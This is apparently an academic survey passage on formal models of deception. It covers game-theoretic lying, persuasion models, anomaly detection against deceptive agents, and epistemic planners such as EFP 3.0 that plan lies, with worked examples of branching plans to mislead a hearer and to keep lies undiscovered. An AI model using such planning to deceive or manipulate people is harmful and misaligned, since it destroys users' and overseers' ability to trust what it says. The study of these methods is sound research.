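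### What a detected lie reveals

Suppose the letting agent has already told Ben that the viewing is on Saturday (p). When Anna says "Sunday", he would normally conclude that she believes it is on Sunday (B_a ¬p) and that she wants him to believe it (G_a B_b ¬p). His existing beliefs about her may rule out the first conclusion.

| What Ben believes about Anna beforehand | What he concludes from "Sunday" |
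|---|---|
| She has the wrong day | She is sincere but mistaken |
| She knows it is on Saturday | She wants him to believe something she thinks false |
| She knows it is on Saturday, and knows that he is aware of this | She is joking or hinting at something |
| Nothing definite | She may be lying or mistaken |

In the second case, Ben can't conclude that Anna believes what she said, but he can still conclude that she wants him to believe it. He can also infer that she wants him to think she is sincere (G_a B_b B_a ¬p). The third case differs because Anna knows that Ben is aware she knows the truth, so she can't hope to deceive him. If they have both just read that the rent has doubled and she says "What a bargain", Ben takes it as irony.

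Ben can infer a further goal from the immediate one. If he believed "Sunday", he would miss the viewing, so Anna probably wants him to miss it. The sceptical Bill in the numbers riddle needed this kind of inference when he caught Anne lying, but he could not make it because the logic modelling him did not represent goals.

However, Ben can use the rule only if he already knows the day and has a view about what Anna believes. In the original story he has no opinion about the day, so he has to judge her aims before he can tell whether she has said anything false.

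### A game that depends on lying

Players of Liar's Dice must always judge a claim in this way, since everyone knows that the other player has a reason to lie. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues analyse a simplified version with a coin. Two players, Anna and Ben, each stake one euro, Anna on heads and Ben on tails. Anna tosses the coin, looks at it and hides it from Ben. If she says "tails", she loses her euro. If she says "heads", she adds a second euro, and Ben must either give up his stake or challenge her by adding a euro of his own. After a challenge, Anna takes the money if the coin landed heads, and otherwise Ben does.

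Anna would never say "tails" after seeing heads, so she has two sensible strategies. The table gives her average gain per round in euros, which is also Ben's average loss.

| Anna's strategy | Ben always gives up | Ben always challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Say what she sees | 0 | ½ |

If Ben believes whatever Anna says, he always gives up, and she can win a euro from him every round by always saying "heads". If he challenges every time, she does better to be honest. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, Anna lies one-third of the time when the coin lands tails, and Ben challenges two-thirds of her claims. She then wins a third of a euro per round on average.

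Over six typical rounds, Anna sees heads three times and tails three times. She says "heads" four times, and three of those claims are true. Her claim should therefore raise Ben's confidence in heads from 50% to 75%. He would have been certain of heads if he had simply believed her, and would have believed tails if he had distrusted her completely. At 75%, he expects to lose one euro whether he gives up or challenges, so he has no reason to prefer either.

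Van Ditmarsch and colleagues say that an honest Anna would win only a sixth of a euro against this Ben, but their payoff table gives a third, exactly as much as she wins by lying. Lying helps her indirectly. If Ben knew that she never lied, he would give up whenever she said "heads", and she would win nothing on average. Lying sometimes gives him a reason to challenge her when she really has heads.

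They also consider a version in which Anna can't look at the coin. She then always says "heads", Ben always challenges, and the game becomes a bet on the coin. They conclude that lies in such a game do not create false beliefs. Anna hopes Ben will believe her but doesn't expect it. If he knows her strategy, his degree of confidence is correct even when she is lying.

### Cheap talk between opponents

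Anna's claim carries information partly because it costs her something. She risks a second euro if she says "heads" and gives up the first if she says "tails". Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing, commits the speaker to nothing and can't be checked. When the speaker and hearer have completely opposed interests, and this is common knowledge between them, cheap talk gives the hearer no information he can use.

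To see why, suppose Ben can go on only one day, thinks Saturday and Sunday equally likely, and gains exactly when Anna loses. If he always went on the day she named, she would name the wrong one, and if he always went on the other day, she would name the right one. Any rule that let him benefit from what she said would give her a reason to say something else. In equilibrium, he picks the right day half the time, as he would if she said nothing.

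This result does not make lying impossible in the original story, because Ben does not know that he and Anna are opponents. It also does not apply when their interests partly coincide. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that messages can then be informative, though they generally become vaguer as the interests diverge. But the result does imply that a speaker can deceive an opponent by words alone only if the hearer is mistaken or uncertain about what she wants or how she reasons.

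### How naive players make lies pay again

Crawford's 2003 model of lying between enemies includes uncertainty about how people reason. His example is D-Day, when the Allies feigned an attack on Calais and landed in Normandy. The speaker names one of two targets, then attacks either one. The hearer can defend only one. The speaker gains nothing by attacking a defended target, 1 by attacking undefended Normandy, and more, say 2, by attacking undefended Calais. The hearer loses whatever the speaker gains.

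Some players are naive and follow fixed rules. Naive speakers all attack Calais, the greater prize, and expect to mislead the hearer into defending Normandy. Liars say "Normandy" because they expect him to believe them, while truth-tellers say "Calais" because they expect him to assume the opposite. Naive hearers are either believers, who defend the place the speaker names, or inverters, who defend the other. Sophisticated players know how common each type is and choose the best reply to the whole mixture, including other sophisticated players.

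Suppose that 50% of speakers are liars, 30% are truth-tellers and 20% are sophisticated, and that 40% of hearers are believers, 10% are inverters and 50% are sophisticated. Suppose also that sophisticated speakers say "Calais" and attack Normandy. A sophisticated hearer who hears "Normandy" knows the speaker is a liar, so he defends Calais. If he hears "Calais", the speaker is more likely to be a truth-teller than sophisticated, and Calais is worth more, so he defends Calais again.

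We can now check whether a sophisticated speaker could do better with another plan.

| Says | Attacks | Wins against | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Calais" | Normandy | believers and sophisticated hearers | 0.9 |
| "Normandy" | Calais | believers | 0.8 |
| "Normandy" | Normandy | inverters and sophisticated hearers | 0.6 |
| "Calais" | Calais | inverters | 0.2 |

The lie about Calais succeeds in equilibrium even against a sophisticated hearer. He knows that sophisticated speakers who say "Calais" attack Normandy, but he can't tell them from the truth-tellers. He keeps defending Calais as long as a·t > s, where t is the share of truth-tellers, s is the share of sophisticated speakers and a is the value of Calais. With 30% truth-tellers and Calais worth 2, the lie would stop working if sophisticated speakers made up more than 60%. They would then have to vary their plans unpredictably,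 as Anna does in Liar's Dice.

It is perhaps too strong to say that this hearer is fooled. He has the right probabilities and makes the best choice he can, but he loses, as people sometimes do on a sound bet. The believers are deceived in the ordinary sense. The speaker gains the same from both kinds of hearer, and she relies on naive speakers to hide her.

### Lies that start from the truth

Some liars are easier to read because they adjust the truth rather than invent freely. In 2012, the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein published a model of persuasion built on this idea. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) describes and generalises the model.

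In the original model, the hearer announces a *codex*, a set of rules that the speaker's answers must satisfy. Each rule has the form "if these answers hold, then that answer must hold". The speaker starts from the true answers. If they break a rule, he may change the answer in its "then" part to comply. More exactly, he can move from a true profile of answers s to a claimed profile s' only if, for every answer he changes, the codex contains a rule whose "if" part holds in both s and s' and whose "then" part gives the new answer.

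Suppose a letting agent asks applicants three yes-or-no questions, and write 1 for yes and 0 for no. One of Glazer and Rubinstein's codices has six rules, such as "if the first two answers are no, the third must be no". The rules accept only 000 and 100. They lead the other applicants along a chain:

```
011 -> 010 -> 110 -> 111 -> 101 -> 001 -> 000
```

An applicant whose true profile is 001 changes his third answer and gets in with 000. One whose true profile is 101 changes his first answer and gets 001, which breaks another rule, and he fails because he doesn't search any further. The codex therefore admits applicants with three of the eight profiles, and those with one of the three have to lie to get in. It works only because applicants can't or don't plan ahead. Anyone who looked for an acceptable set of answers could enter 000 straight away.

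Conradie and colleagues drop the codex and keep the relation between the truth and the claims it might produce, which they name after the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser. His annals describe the burning of a grain field as the conquest of a territory. The biblical historian Baruch Halpern reads such annals by asking what is the least the king could have done to justify the claim, which assumes that he did something. A speaker may stay close to the truth because he cannot imagine a better lie, or because his audience knows too much.

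Let S be the set of possible states and W the *winning set*, the states the speaker would like the hearer to believe in. A *Tiglath-Pileser relation* R connects each state to the states the speaker might claim if it were true. It has to meet three conditions:

- the speaker has something to claim in every state;
- in a winning state, he claims exactly that state;
- in any other state, he either claims only winning states or tells the truth.

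If the speaker claims s', a hearer who knows R can infer that the true state belongs to R⁻¹[s'], the set of states in which the speaker might have claimed s'.

### Reasoning back from a claim

Suppose the letting agent wants Ben to think he has competition for the flat, so that he pays a deposit quickly. There may be many other applicants, one or none, so S = {many, one, none} and W = {many, one}. If there are other applicants, she says how many. If there are none, she says there are many:

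R = {(many, many), (one, one), (none, many)}

Ben can now work out what each claim means:

- R⁻¹[many] = {many, none}
- R⁻¹[one] = {one}

If she says "many", he should suspect that there may be no applicants. He can believe her if she says "one", because a letting agent who follows R never says "one" when there are none.

This inference is correct only if she follows R. Conradie and colleagues distinguish five cases by who reasons strategically. A non-strategic speaker follows R, and a non-strategic hearer believes what he hears. The table shows what happens when there are in fact no other applicants.

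| Who is strategic? | The letting agent says | Ben concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | "many" | many |
| Only the letting agent, who knows that Ben isn't | "many" or "one" | whatever she says |
| Only Ben, who knows that she isn't | "many" | many or none |
| Both, but Ben thinks she isn't | "one" | one |
| Both, and Ben knows she is | "one" | nothing about the number |

Reasoning backwards protects Ben in the third case, because he still considers the true state possible, but in the fourth it leads him to a false belief. The letting agent knows that he distrusts big claims and trusts small ones, so she makes a small claim. A naive Ben would also have believed "one", but the suspicious Ben believes it because he has thought about how letting agents lie.

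In the fifth case, Ben knows that she would say "one" whatever the truth was, so her claim is no longer evidence. As in the cheap-talk result, Ben can use her words only as long as something makes them depend on the facts, and nothing does when a strategic speaker knows his method.

### Setting two speakers against each other

A hearer can sometimes learn more from two self-interested speakers than from one. In another model by Glazer and Rubinstein, two people, Pro and Con, dispute a prize. Pro deserves it if exactly one of three facts holds, and Con deserves it otherwise. Conradie and colleagues show that no codex for a single speaker could admit exactly the profiles in which Pro deserves the prize. With a codex for each speaker, the hearer can still work out who deserves it.

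Suppose the true profile is 110, so Con deserves the prize and claims 110 truthfully. Pro, following his codex, makes several small changes and claims 100. The hearer infers that the truth must be 110, because Con would have claimed 000 if 100 were true. The method works because the two codices never allow one speaker to get from profile s to profile t and the other to get back from t to s.

Suppose that Pro knows how Con will answer and how the hearer will reason, and claims 010 instead. If 010 were true, Con's codex would lead Con to claim 110, as Con just did. If 110 were true, the hearer would expect Pro to claim 100 rather than 010. The hearer therefore takes Con's true claim as evidence for Pro's lie, concludes that the truth is 010, and gives Pro the prize.

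The hearer is most likely to notice this kind of manipulation when two speakers make a pair of claims that non-strategic speakers would never make together. Conradie and colleagues show that the number of such pairs is greatest when the speakers' winning sets are about the same size. But the hearer can learn from such a pair only that someone has departed from the expected relation, not who did or what the truth is.

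### A false picture of the speaker's aims

So far the hearer has known what the speaker wants. More often he has to infer it from what the speaker says and does, which lets the speaker mislead him about it. Conradie and colleagues illustrate this with a story from Amsterdam around 1950.

A small textile dealer received an unexpected invitation to lunch with a director of his bank. The director asked the dealer what he thought of the economic climate, which was odd, because the bank knew more about it than he did. Over dessert, the director mentioned that one of the dealer's important customers was doing very well. The dealer excused himself to wash his hands, ran out to a telephone booth, and told his office to stop all deliveries to that firm and reclaim the goods already supplied. Two weeks later the firm was bankrupt. The bank was its largest creditor and had the first right to sell any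 stock the firm held.

The formal version has two episodes. The first is the dealer's earlier experience, in which the bank appears knowledgeable and solves its clients' problems. The dealer concludes that clients need the bank more than it needs any one of them, and that the bank likes to appear knowledgeable. In the second episode, the director asks for advice, so the bank appears to know less and to need its clients more, which contradicts both conclusions.

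An ordinary listener then reasons that people say things against their own interest only when they can't honestly avoid it. So he accepts everything the director says during the lunch, including the claim that the customer's business is sound, which he can't check. A strategic listener asks whether the director could have had a reason to speak against self-interest. If so, he accepts only what he can verify and believes the opposite of the rest. He concludes that the bank is well informed after all and that the business is in trouble.

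The speaker first lets the hearer form a view of his aims. He then appears to act against them, so that the hearer mistakes a planned statement for a reluctant admission. Halpern finds the same technique in the biblical story of King David. The narrator clears David of blame for a series of deaths that benefited him, then admits that David took Bathsheba and had her husband killed. Readers who accept this admission also accept that her later son, Solomon, was David's. Halpern suspects that David may have committed every murder in the story except this one, and that the narrator blamed him for it to protect Solomon's claim to the throne.

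The strategic rule explains both readings, but it is crude because it reverses every claim in the episode that the hearer can't check, including those the speaker made only in passing. Conradie and colleagues acknowledge that a better rule would treat different claims differently. The rule is also as predictable as the one it replaces. A director who expected the dealer to reverse his words could praise a sound firm to make the dealer stop supplying it.

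The Amsterdam story is also weak evidence for the rule, since we know how it ended and the model's background assumptions were chosen to fit. The dealer didn't need to be anywhere near certain that the firm was failing to justify the telephone call. A serious doubt was enough, because he could lose all his unpaid goods if he trusted the director.

### Hearers who notice that something is wrong

All these defences require the hearer to work out what the speaker is doing. In many models of limited reasoning, a hearer at one level can represent only speakers at lower levels. He can't discover a more sophisticated speaker by ordinary inference, because none of the possibilities he considers includes her, and more evidence only helps him choose among wrong explanations.

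*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates such a hearer as the receiver in a twelve-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of some money, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver thinks that the sender either makes random offers or follows a simple rule of raising her offer when he refuses. He holds out for more if he thinks she follows the rule, but accepts anything if he thinks her offers are random, since refusing would not change the next one.

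A more sophisticated sender exploits this by pretending to be random. She opens with a fairly high offer, which the rule-following senders would be unlikely to make, and the receiver concludes that she is random. She then cuts her offers sharply, but he doesn't change his mind, because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. She deceives him through her offers alone, without needing false statements, and keeps on average between 40% and 70% more than he expects her to, depending on her own minimum demand.

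Alon and colleagues then give the receiver two checks. One compares his total winnings with what he should have earned from the type of sender he believes he is facing. The other tests whether the series of offers looks typical of that type. For instance, a long run of identical low offers can be compressed much more than a random series. If no type he knows passes both checks, the receiver concludes that he doesn't understand the sender and refuses every later offer. This costs him money too, but it costs the sender more than she would lose by treating him better.

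The sender can predict these checks and adapts to them. She still pretends to be random, but she has to vary her offers and let the receiver earn a plausible amount. The receiver never discovers her plan, but his checks make it less profitable. In one setting, they cut the ratio of her winnings to his by more than 40%.

The checks also produce false alarms. When Alon and colleagues made them very strict, the receiver often broke off the game with a sender who was in fact random, and earned almost nothing. Some settings also lowered his winnings against a deceptive sender by more than half, because the game ended early or she preferred not to deal with him. No single setting was best against every sender. The researchers suggest that oversensitive checks might contribute to paranoia, though their simulations don't test this.

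With such a check, Ben wouldn't need to guess Anna's motives. He would only need to notice that he does worse after taking her advice than he should if she were a friend. But he would need a series of results, and Anna plans to mislead him only once. Until then, her record looks like that of any honest colleague. Alon and colleagues recognise the problem of a last-minute betrayal and leave it to future work.

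### Where the reasoning stops

If Ben knows that letting agents without applicants say "one", he can distrust that claim too. The letting agent may foresee this and go back to saying "many", but Ben may foresee that as well, and so on. Each extra level of reasoning about what the other knows can reverse the best choice, which raises the question of whether a theory of deception can rest on such reasoning.

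Game theorists address this kind of reasoning by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In Liar's Dice, Anna can announce beforehand that she will lie after one-third of the tails, and Ben can announce that he will challenge two-thirds of her claims. Neither can use this knowledge to do better, so reasoning one step further doesn't help. Conradie and colleagues find a similar result for two strategic speakers in one of their examples. No pair of fixed claims is stable, but if each speaker chooses at random between the right two claims, neither has an advantage on average.

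Equilibrium ends the regress only for players who know a great deal about one another. It describes strategies that would be stable if both sides had them, but it doesn't explain how two strangers would arrive at them after a single remark about a viewing. If interests are completely opposed and everyone knows it, equilibrium also removes the false beliefs that a theory of deception is meant to explain.

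The other answer is that people stop reasoning after a few steps. On this view, a speaker can deceive any hearer by reasoning one step further than the hearer does. This fits the letting agent's modest lie and the sender who pretended to be random, but it doesn't predict where a particular hearer will stop. Experiments are needed to find out how far people reason.

Crawford's model combines the two answers. Its naive players stop reasoning early, while its sophisticated players are in equilibrium with everyone else. This seems the most promising approach to deception because some lies can succeed without every hearer being naive. But the speaker must still know how common each kind of hearer is, and even then Anna would not know which kind Ben is.

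More reasoning won't necessarily help the speaker. If she wrongly thinks Ben is suspicious of her, she may tell him the truth, expecting him to disbelieve it, and so send him to the viewing. She needs to find out what he thinks of her before she chooses her words.

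## Planning a deception that branches on the hearer's beliefs

Anna can't count on Ben to believe what she tells him in the way that a tea-making robot can count on a cup to stay where it is put. Field and Ramsay use a similar comparison in *How to change a person's mind* to introduce their program for planning lies, bluffs and jokes. In their view, a hearer's reaction depends largely on what he thinks of the claim, whether he thinks the speaker means well, and whether he thinks she is a reliable source. The speaker has to judge all three before she chooses her words.

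In one of Field and Ramsay's examples, John is bird-watching with Sally and wants to impress her. He takes her for a beginner, so when a large bird he can't identify lands nearby, he says "There's a dodo!" Sally knows it is a buzzard. She still thinks John means well, but she now considers him an unreliable source. In another example, John says "There's an albatross!" when yet another pigeon lands. Both of them know this is false, and John expects Sally to laugh. A planner therefore cannot assign a fixed effect to a sentence. Field and Ramsay's program works backwards from the belief the speaker wants to produce, because a speaker can say almost anything at any moment, which leaves too many sentences to try.

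### The planning task

Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, state the problem in terms of epistemic models. An *epistemic planning task* has three parts:

- an initial epistemic model;
- a finite set of available actions, each represented by an action model;
- a goal formula, which can be about facts, beliefs, or beliefs about beliefs.

A solution is a sequence of actions that leads to a model where the goal formula is true, with each action possible when it is applied. A computer can search for a solution by applying every action to the initial model, then to each resulting model, and so on, checking the goal formula each time.

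Anna's goal in the viewing story could be for Ben to believe that the viewing is on the wrong day. She could also want more, such as for him to still trust her afterwards.

Because Anna is planning, the initial model has to represent the situation as she sees it. Bolander and Andersen therefore mark every world that, for all the planner knows, may be the actual one, and the plan has to work in each of them.

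### Plans with branches

A fixed sequence of actions may work in some of these worlds and fail in others. *Conditional Epistemic Planning* (Andersen, Bolander and Jensen, 2012) handles this by letting plans branch. A *strong* plan always reaches the goal, while a *weak* plan might. The paper's algorithm finds both kinds, but only for a single agent.

Cabalar, Fandinno and Fariñas del Cerro (2019), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic with ASP Updates*, explain such plans with the example of a thief outside a dark vault who knows that a diamond is on either the left or the right pedestal. She can go in, switch on the light, and take the diamond from the right pedestal if it is there and from the left one if it isn't. While planning, she doesn't know which branch she will follow, but she knows she will be able to tell once the light is on. In the model, switching on the light removes her arrows between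 the "left" world and the "right" world, so the two worlds are indistinguishable only at plan time. If she left the light off, they would be indistinguishable at run time too, and she could not follow an instruction that began "if the diamond is on the right".

The thief could instead feel her way to both pedestals in the dark and take whatever is there. A liar usually can't try everything this way, because the hearer remembers the first attempt when the liar makes the second.

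### Arrows with conditions

Branches let Anna choose her message according to what Ben believes. She also needs a model in which his reaction depends on his beliefs. *Edge-conditioned* action models provide this by attaching conditions to the arrows between events. A *conditional update plan* combines the two, so both its branches and the effects of its messages depend on the hearer's beliefs.

Bolander introduced these models in 2018 with conditions on the world where an arrow starts. *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) adds conditions on the world where the arrow ends. A conditioned arrow for b from event e to event f has the form (e:φ, f:ψ). After the update, b has an arrow from the pair (w, e) to the pair (v, f) if he already had an arrow from w to v, φ is true at w, and ψ is true at v.

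Suppose Ben believes Anna if he thinks she wishes him well (g), believes the opposite of what she says if he thinks she doesn't, and ignores her if he is unsure. We can then model her announcement of σ with only one event, e, whose precondition is always true, and three conditioned arrows for Ben from e to itself.

| Ben's state | Conditioned arrow | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Believes g | (e: B_b g, e: σ) | Keeps only arrows to worlds where σ is true |
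| Believes ¬g | (e: B_b ¬g, e: ¬σ) | Keeps only arrows to worlds where σ is false |
| Unsure about g | (e: ¬B_b g ∧ ¬B_b ¬g, e: ⊤) | Keeps all his arrows |

The symbol ⊤ stands for a formula that is always true. Anna's arrow has no conditions, so her announcement doesn't change her beliefs about the facts. By introspection, the same row of the table applies at every world Ben considers possible.

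Guiraud, Herzig and Lorini's logic of announced goals had no link between what Ben thinks Anna wants and whether he believes what she says. The conditioned arrows add one, but whoever builds the model has to specify it. The table doesn't show why a distrustful Ben believes the opposite of what he hears instead of ignoring it.

A standard action model can represent the same announcement, but it needs separate events for each combination of the hearers' states. With five hearers, each in one of three states, there are 243 combinations. Each combination requires one event where σ is true and one where it is false, for a total of 486. The edge-conditioned model has one event, with three arrows for each hearer. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model are equally expressive, but that the standard kind may have to be exponentially larger.

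They use the conditions to represent attention. Someone who doesn't attend to part of a message mistakes the message for one without that part. In their example, Ann believes she will take in all of a job application, but she notices only the research record. An AI assistant doesn't know which parts she will notice but correctly assumes that she overestimates her attention. A deceiver who knew which parts a hearer skips could disclose an awkward fact in those parts.

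### An illustration with two roads

Suppose the letting agent will give the flat to the first person who brings a deposit to the office. Two roads lead there, and after a storm only one is safe. Let p now stand for "the north road is safe", so ¬p means the south road is safe. Anna knows p and wants Ben to go south. She doesn't wish him well, so g is false. Ben has no opinion about which road is safe. He will take the one he believes to be safe, or wait for the traffic report if he can't decide.

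Anna doesn't know what Ben thinks of her. She considers three worlds possible, and in each of them p is true and g is false.

| World | Ben's arrows lead to worlds where | Ben believes |
|---|---|---|
| t | g is true and either road may be safe | that she wishes him well |
| d | g is false and either road may be safe | that she doesn't |
| u | g may be true or false and either road may be safe | neither |

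The goal formula is B_b ¬p ∧ ¬B_b p. The second conjunct rules out plans that make Ben's beliefs inconsistent. If Anna told a trusting Ben that the south road was safe and then that the north road was, he would lose all his arrows and so believe every formula. B_b ¬p would then be true, but he would not drive south.

Besides naming a road, Anna can tell Ben that his back tyre is low. This is true, and he can check it. If Ben is unsure about Anna, he looks at the tyre, sees that she is right, and concludes that she wishes him well. He keeps only his arrows to worlds where the tyre is low and g is true. This conclusion is rash, since a patient liar would also have told him about the tyre. If he is in either of the other two states, he treats the remark like any other announcement.

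The plan has three branches:

```
if Ben believes g:        say "the south road is safe"
if Ben believes not-g:    say "the north road is safe"
if Ben is unsure:         say "your back tyre is low"
                          then say "the south road is safe"
```

At t, Ben keeps only his arrows to worlds where the south road is safe, so he believes the lie. At d, he hears that the north road is safe and keeps only his arrows to worlds where it isn't, so he goes south too. At u, the remark about the tyre leaves him with arrows only to worlds where g is true. His beliefs about Anna are now the same as at t, and he believes her lie.

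No fixed sequence of these statements would work in all three worlds. To send Ben south, Anna must never tell a trusting Ben that the north road is safe or a distrustful Ben that the south road is safe. But she can combine the branch for a trusting Ben with the one where she must first earn his trust. The remark about the tyre does no harm if he already trusts her, so she can make it in both cases and then lie.

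In the middle branch, Anna deceives Ben with a true statement that she believes. It isn't a half-truth, because she doesn't want him to believe what she says. The deception works only because there are just two roads. With a third road, a distrustful Ben would conclude only that the north road was unsafe, and he would still have to choose between the other two.

### Finding out which branch to follow

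Anna can't carry out this plan yet, because she has arrows between t, d and u and so can't tell which of its conditions holds. The plan is useful only if she already knows what Ben thinks of her or can find out before she mentions the roads.

She can use the remark about the tyre to find out. A trusting Ben fetches the pump and an unsure Ben goes to look, but a distrustful Ben assumes that the tyre is fine and stays where he is. Watching him removes Anna's arrows between d and the other two worlds. She may still be unable to tell t from u, since a trusting Ben might also look before he starts pumping, but this doesn't matter because her next statement is the same in both. Her plan is now:

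```
say "your back tyre is low"
if Ben goes to the tyre:  say "the south road is safe"
otherwise:                say "the north road is safe"
```

This is a strong plan for the three worlds Anna considers possible. Her remark wins Ben over if he is unsure and reveals whether he is distrustful. She has to make it first, because otherwise she might name the wrong road.

If she has no time for it, she has to guess, and some wrong guesses are worse than others. If she lies to an unsure Ben, he ignores her and waits for the traffic report. If she mistakes a trusting Ben for a distrustful one, she tells him the right road, and he arrives sooner than if she had said nothing. The distinction between strong and weak plans doesn't help her here, because it leaves out how likely a weak plan is to succeed and what happens if it fails.

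### Misjudging Ben by one level

Suppose a colleague tells Anna that Ben no longer trusts her. Anna skips the remark about the tyre and says that the north road is safe, expecting Ben to avoid it. But the colleague has also told Ben about this conversation. Ben reasons that Anna wants to mislead him and expects him to believe the opposite of whatever she says, so she must have named the safe road, and he drives north.

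Anna was right that Ben distrusted her. She was wrong about what he believed she knew.

| What Ben believes | How he takes "this road is safe" | What Anna has to say |
|---|---|---|
| g | It is safe | "South" |
| ¬g, and that Anna thinks he trusts her | It isn't safe | "North" |
| ¬g, and that Anna knows he distrusts her | It is safe | "South" |

The condition in Anna's plan was B_b ¬g, which is true in both of the last two rows. To distinguish them, the plan needs another condition, B_b B_a B_b ¬g, "Ben believes that Anna believes that Ben believes she doesn't wish him well". Anna then also has to know whether this condition is true.

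Watching how Ben reacted to her remark about the tyre could have saved her plan. If he took it at face value too, he would have gone to look, and she would then have told him that the south road was safe. But if he realised that she was testing him, he could have stayed put on purpose and waited for her to name the right road.

Anna could also decide that such a Ben is too unlikely to plan for. *Don't Plan for the Unexpected* (Andersen, Bolander and Jensen, 2013) uses plausibility models, which let a planner rank the possibilities and disregard the remote ones. This keeps plans short, but a plan that is strong only for the plausible cases can fail if Ben's actual state of mind is one Anna disregarded.

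### Keeping a lie alive for long enough

A lie about the roads works only until Ben discovers the flood. If there is a warning sign at the first bend, he will turn round after five minutes and may still reach the office first. Anna therefore has to consider both whether he will believe the lie and when he will discover it.

*Strategic Deception in Agents* (Christian, 2004) describes a program that takes this into account. The program plans what to tell a target so that, in pursuing her own goals, she also achieves the deceiver's. Its model of the target includes her goals, the actions available to her, what she knows for certain, what she only believes, and what she will notice along the way.

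In Christian's example, Danielle's car has broken down, and she is walking to a petrol station to phone for help. A passer-by, who is a serial killer and wants to get her into his house, tells her that the station's phone is out of order and offers her the use of his.

| What he tells her | True? | Purpose | When could she find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a phone in his house | Yes | Gives her a reason to go there | – |
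| It works | No | Makes the plan seem worth following | When she tries it, inside the house |
| The phone at the petrol station is out of order | No | Stops her going there | If she goes there anyway |

Danielle will never be able to phone for help from the house, but the killer only needs her to believe otherwise until she is indoors. The program requires every lie to meet two conditions until the deceiver achieves his goal. The target must not attempt any action that would fail because the statement is false, and she must not observe anything that reveals the lie. If opening a box would expose the lie, the deceiver can plan to keep her out of the room at first and close the box before she comes in.

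The deception can also fail if Danielle prefers a different plan. She might hear about the phone in the house and still choose the one at the petrol station. The program searches for such *competing plans*, which would achieve the target's goals at least as quickly as the intended plan but wouldn't achieve the deceiver's. When it finds one, it looks for a belief that the plan depends on and adds a lie about it, if she won't discover this lie too early either. It then searches again. If it can't safely block a competing plan, it has to change the plan she is meant to follow.

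The lie about the petrol station blocks a competing plan and is also unlikely to be discovered, because a target who believes it has no reason to go and check. Anna's claim that the letting agent's office was closed until Monday worked the same way. It gave Ben no reason to ring the office, and a call would have revealed both of her lies.

The program gives the target only the facts she needs for the intended plan, since any extra fact might suggest a different one. The more she knows, the more competing plans the program has to block, and a target who knows enough can't be deceived. The program can also miss a competing plan that she finds, because its search isn't exhaustive.

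Christian's planner covers timing in more detail than the logics do, but its model of the hearer is much simpler. Danielle believes anything that doesn't contradict what she knows for certain, and she never considers what the stranger wants. A separate process determines which lies she would find credible. The program also produces all its statements at once, before she starts planning, so it controls when she discovers a lie but not when she hears it. Anna's plan also depends on the order of the statements.

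### A planner that can lie

General epistemic planners took longer to include lies. *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2021) noted that existing languages for describing epistemic actions could not fully handle trust, dishonesty or deception. In *Planning in Multi-Agent Domains with Untruthful Announcements*, Pham, Son and Pontelli (2023) presented EFP 3.0, which they believe is the first epistemic planner that can include untruthful announcements in its plans. Field and Ramsay's program had already planned lies, but it did so by proving theorems about beliefs instead of updating a model of possible worlds.

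EFP 3.0 represents each situation as an epistemic model and each action as an edge-conditioned action model. Actions can change facts, let agents observe something, or be announcements. Announcements can be truthful, lying or "misleading", Pham and colleagues' word for bluffing. For each action, the user specifies who observes it fully, who knows only that it is happening, and who misses it.

In the paper's main example, agents A, B and C are in a room with a locked box that contains a coin. The coin shows tails, but none of them knows this. A has the key. She wants to find out how the coin lies and make the others believe the opposite. She can do it in five steps:

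1. Signal to B to look at the box.
2. Signal to C to look at the box.
3. Open the box.
4. Look inside.
5. Announce that the coin shows heads.

B and C have to be looking when A makes the announcement, or they will miss it. A has to look inside before she speaks because she doesn't yet know which announcement would be a lie.

A hearer in EFP 3.0 accepts an announcement if he has no settled belief about it and can't tell that the speaker is being untruthful. Otherwise he keeps his belief, even if it is wrong. He is therefore a sceptical hearer who can also recognise some lies about matters he has no opinion on. He never concludes the opposite of what he hears, so the planner can't find the branch in which Anna deceives Ben by telling the truth.

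He also doesn't consider what the speaker wants. A user could add the basic fact "Ben trusts Anna" and specify that Ben observes her announcements only if that fact is true. But then a distrustful Ben wouldn't notice that Anna had spoken, which is different from hearing her and not believing her.

EFP 3.0 also doesn't produce branching plans. It can start from several possible initial models, but it searches for a single sequence of actions that reaches the goal from all of them. Given only Anna's two statements about the roads and her remark about the tyre, it would find no plan, even if it could represent a hearer who inverts.

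Pham and colleagues tested the planner on four standard problems, adding goals that require false beliefs. One is the coin in the box. In Grapevine, agents move between rooms and share secrets with whoever is there. In Selective Communication, agents in neighbouring rooms can overhear them. In Collaboration and Communication, agents look for boxes along a corridor and tell one another where the boxes are. The planner either tries all shorter plans before longer ones or uses a heuristic that favours situations where more parts of the goal are already true. Times are in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

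| Problem with lies | Steps in shortest plan | Trying shorter plans first | With the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the box, 3 agents | 4 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Coin in the box, 3 agents | 6 | 35.73 | 1.34 |
| Grapevine, 3 agents, 2 rooms | 2 | 4.15 | 1.28 |
| Grapevine, 3 agents, 2 rooms | 4 | 2,012.80 | 3.41 |
| Selective Communication, 9 agents, 11 rooms | 10 | 902.84 | 3.54 (13 steps) |
| Collaboration, 2 agents, 2 boxes, 3 rooms | 7 | 1,349.77 | no plan found |

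Pham and colleagues say that the planner scales up reasonably well. With the heuristic it often does, although its plans may be longer than necessary and it sometimes finds none. Without the heuristic, each extra step takes about eight times as long as the one before in the coin problem, and about twenty times as long in Grapevine. Two earlier versions of the planner could not represent lies, so they solved none of the problems with lies, and their failures there are not evidence that they were slow. On a truthful Grapevine problem with a five-step plan, the fastest earlier version took 24 seconds and EFP 3.0 took 1,288 seconds.

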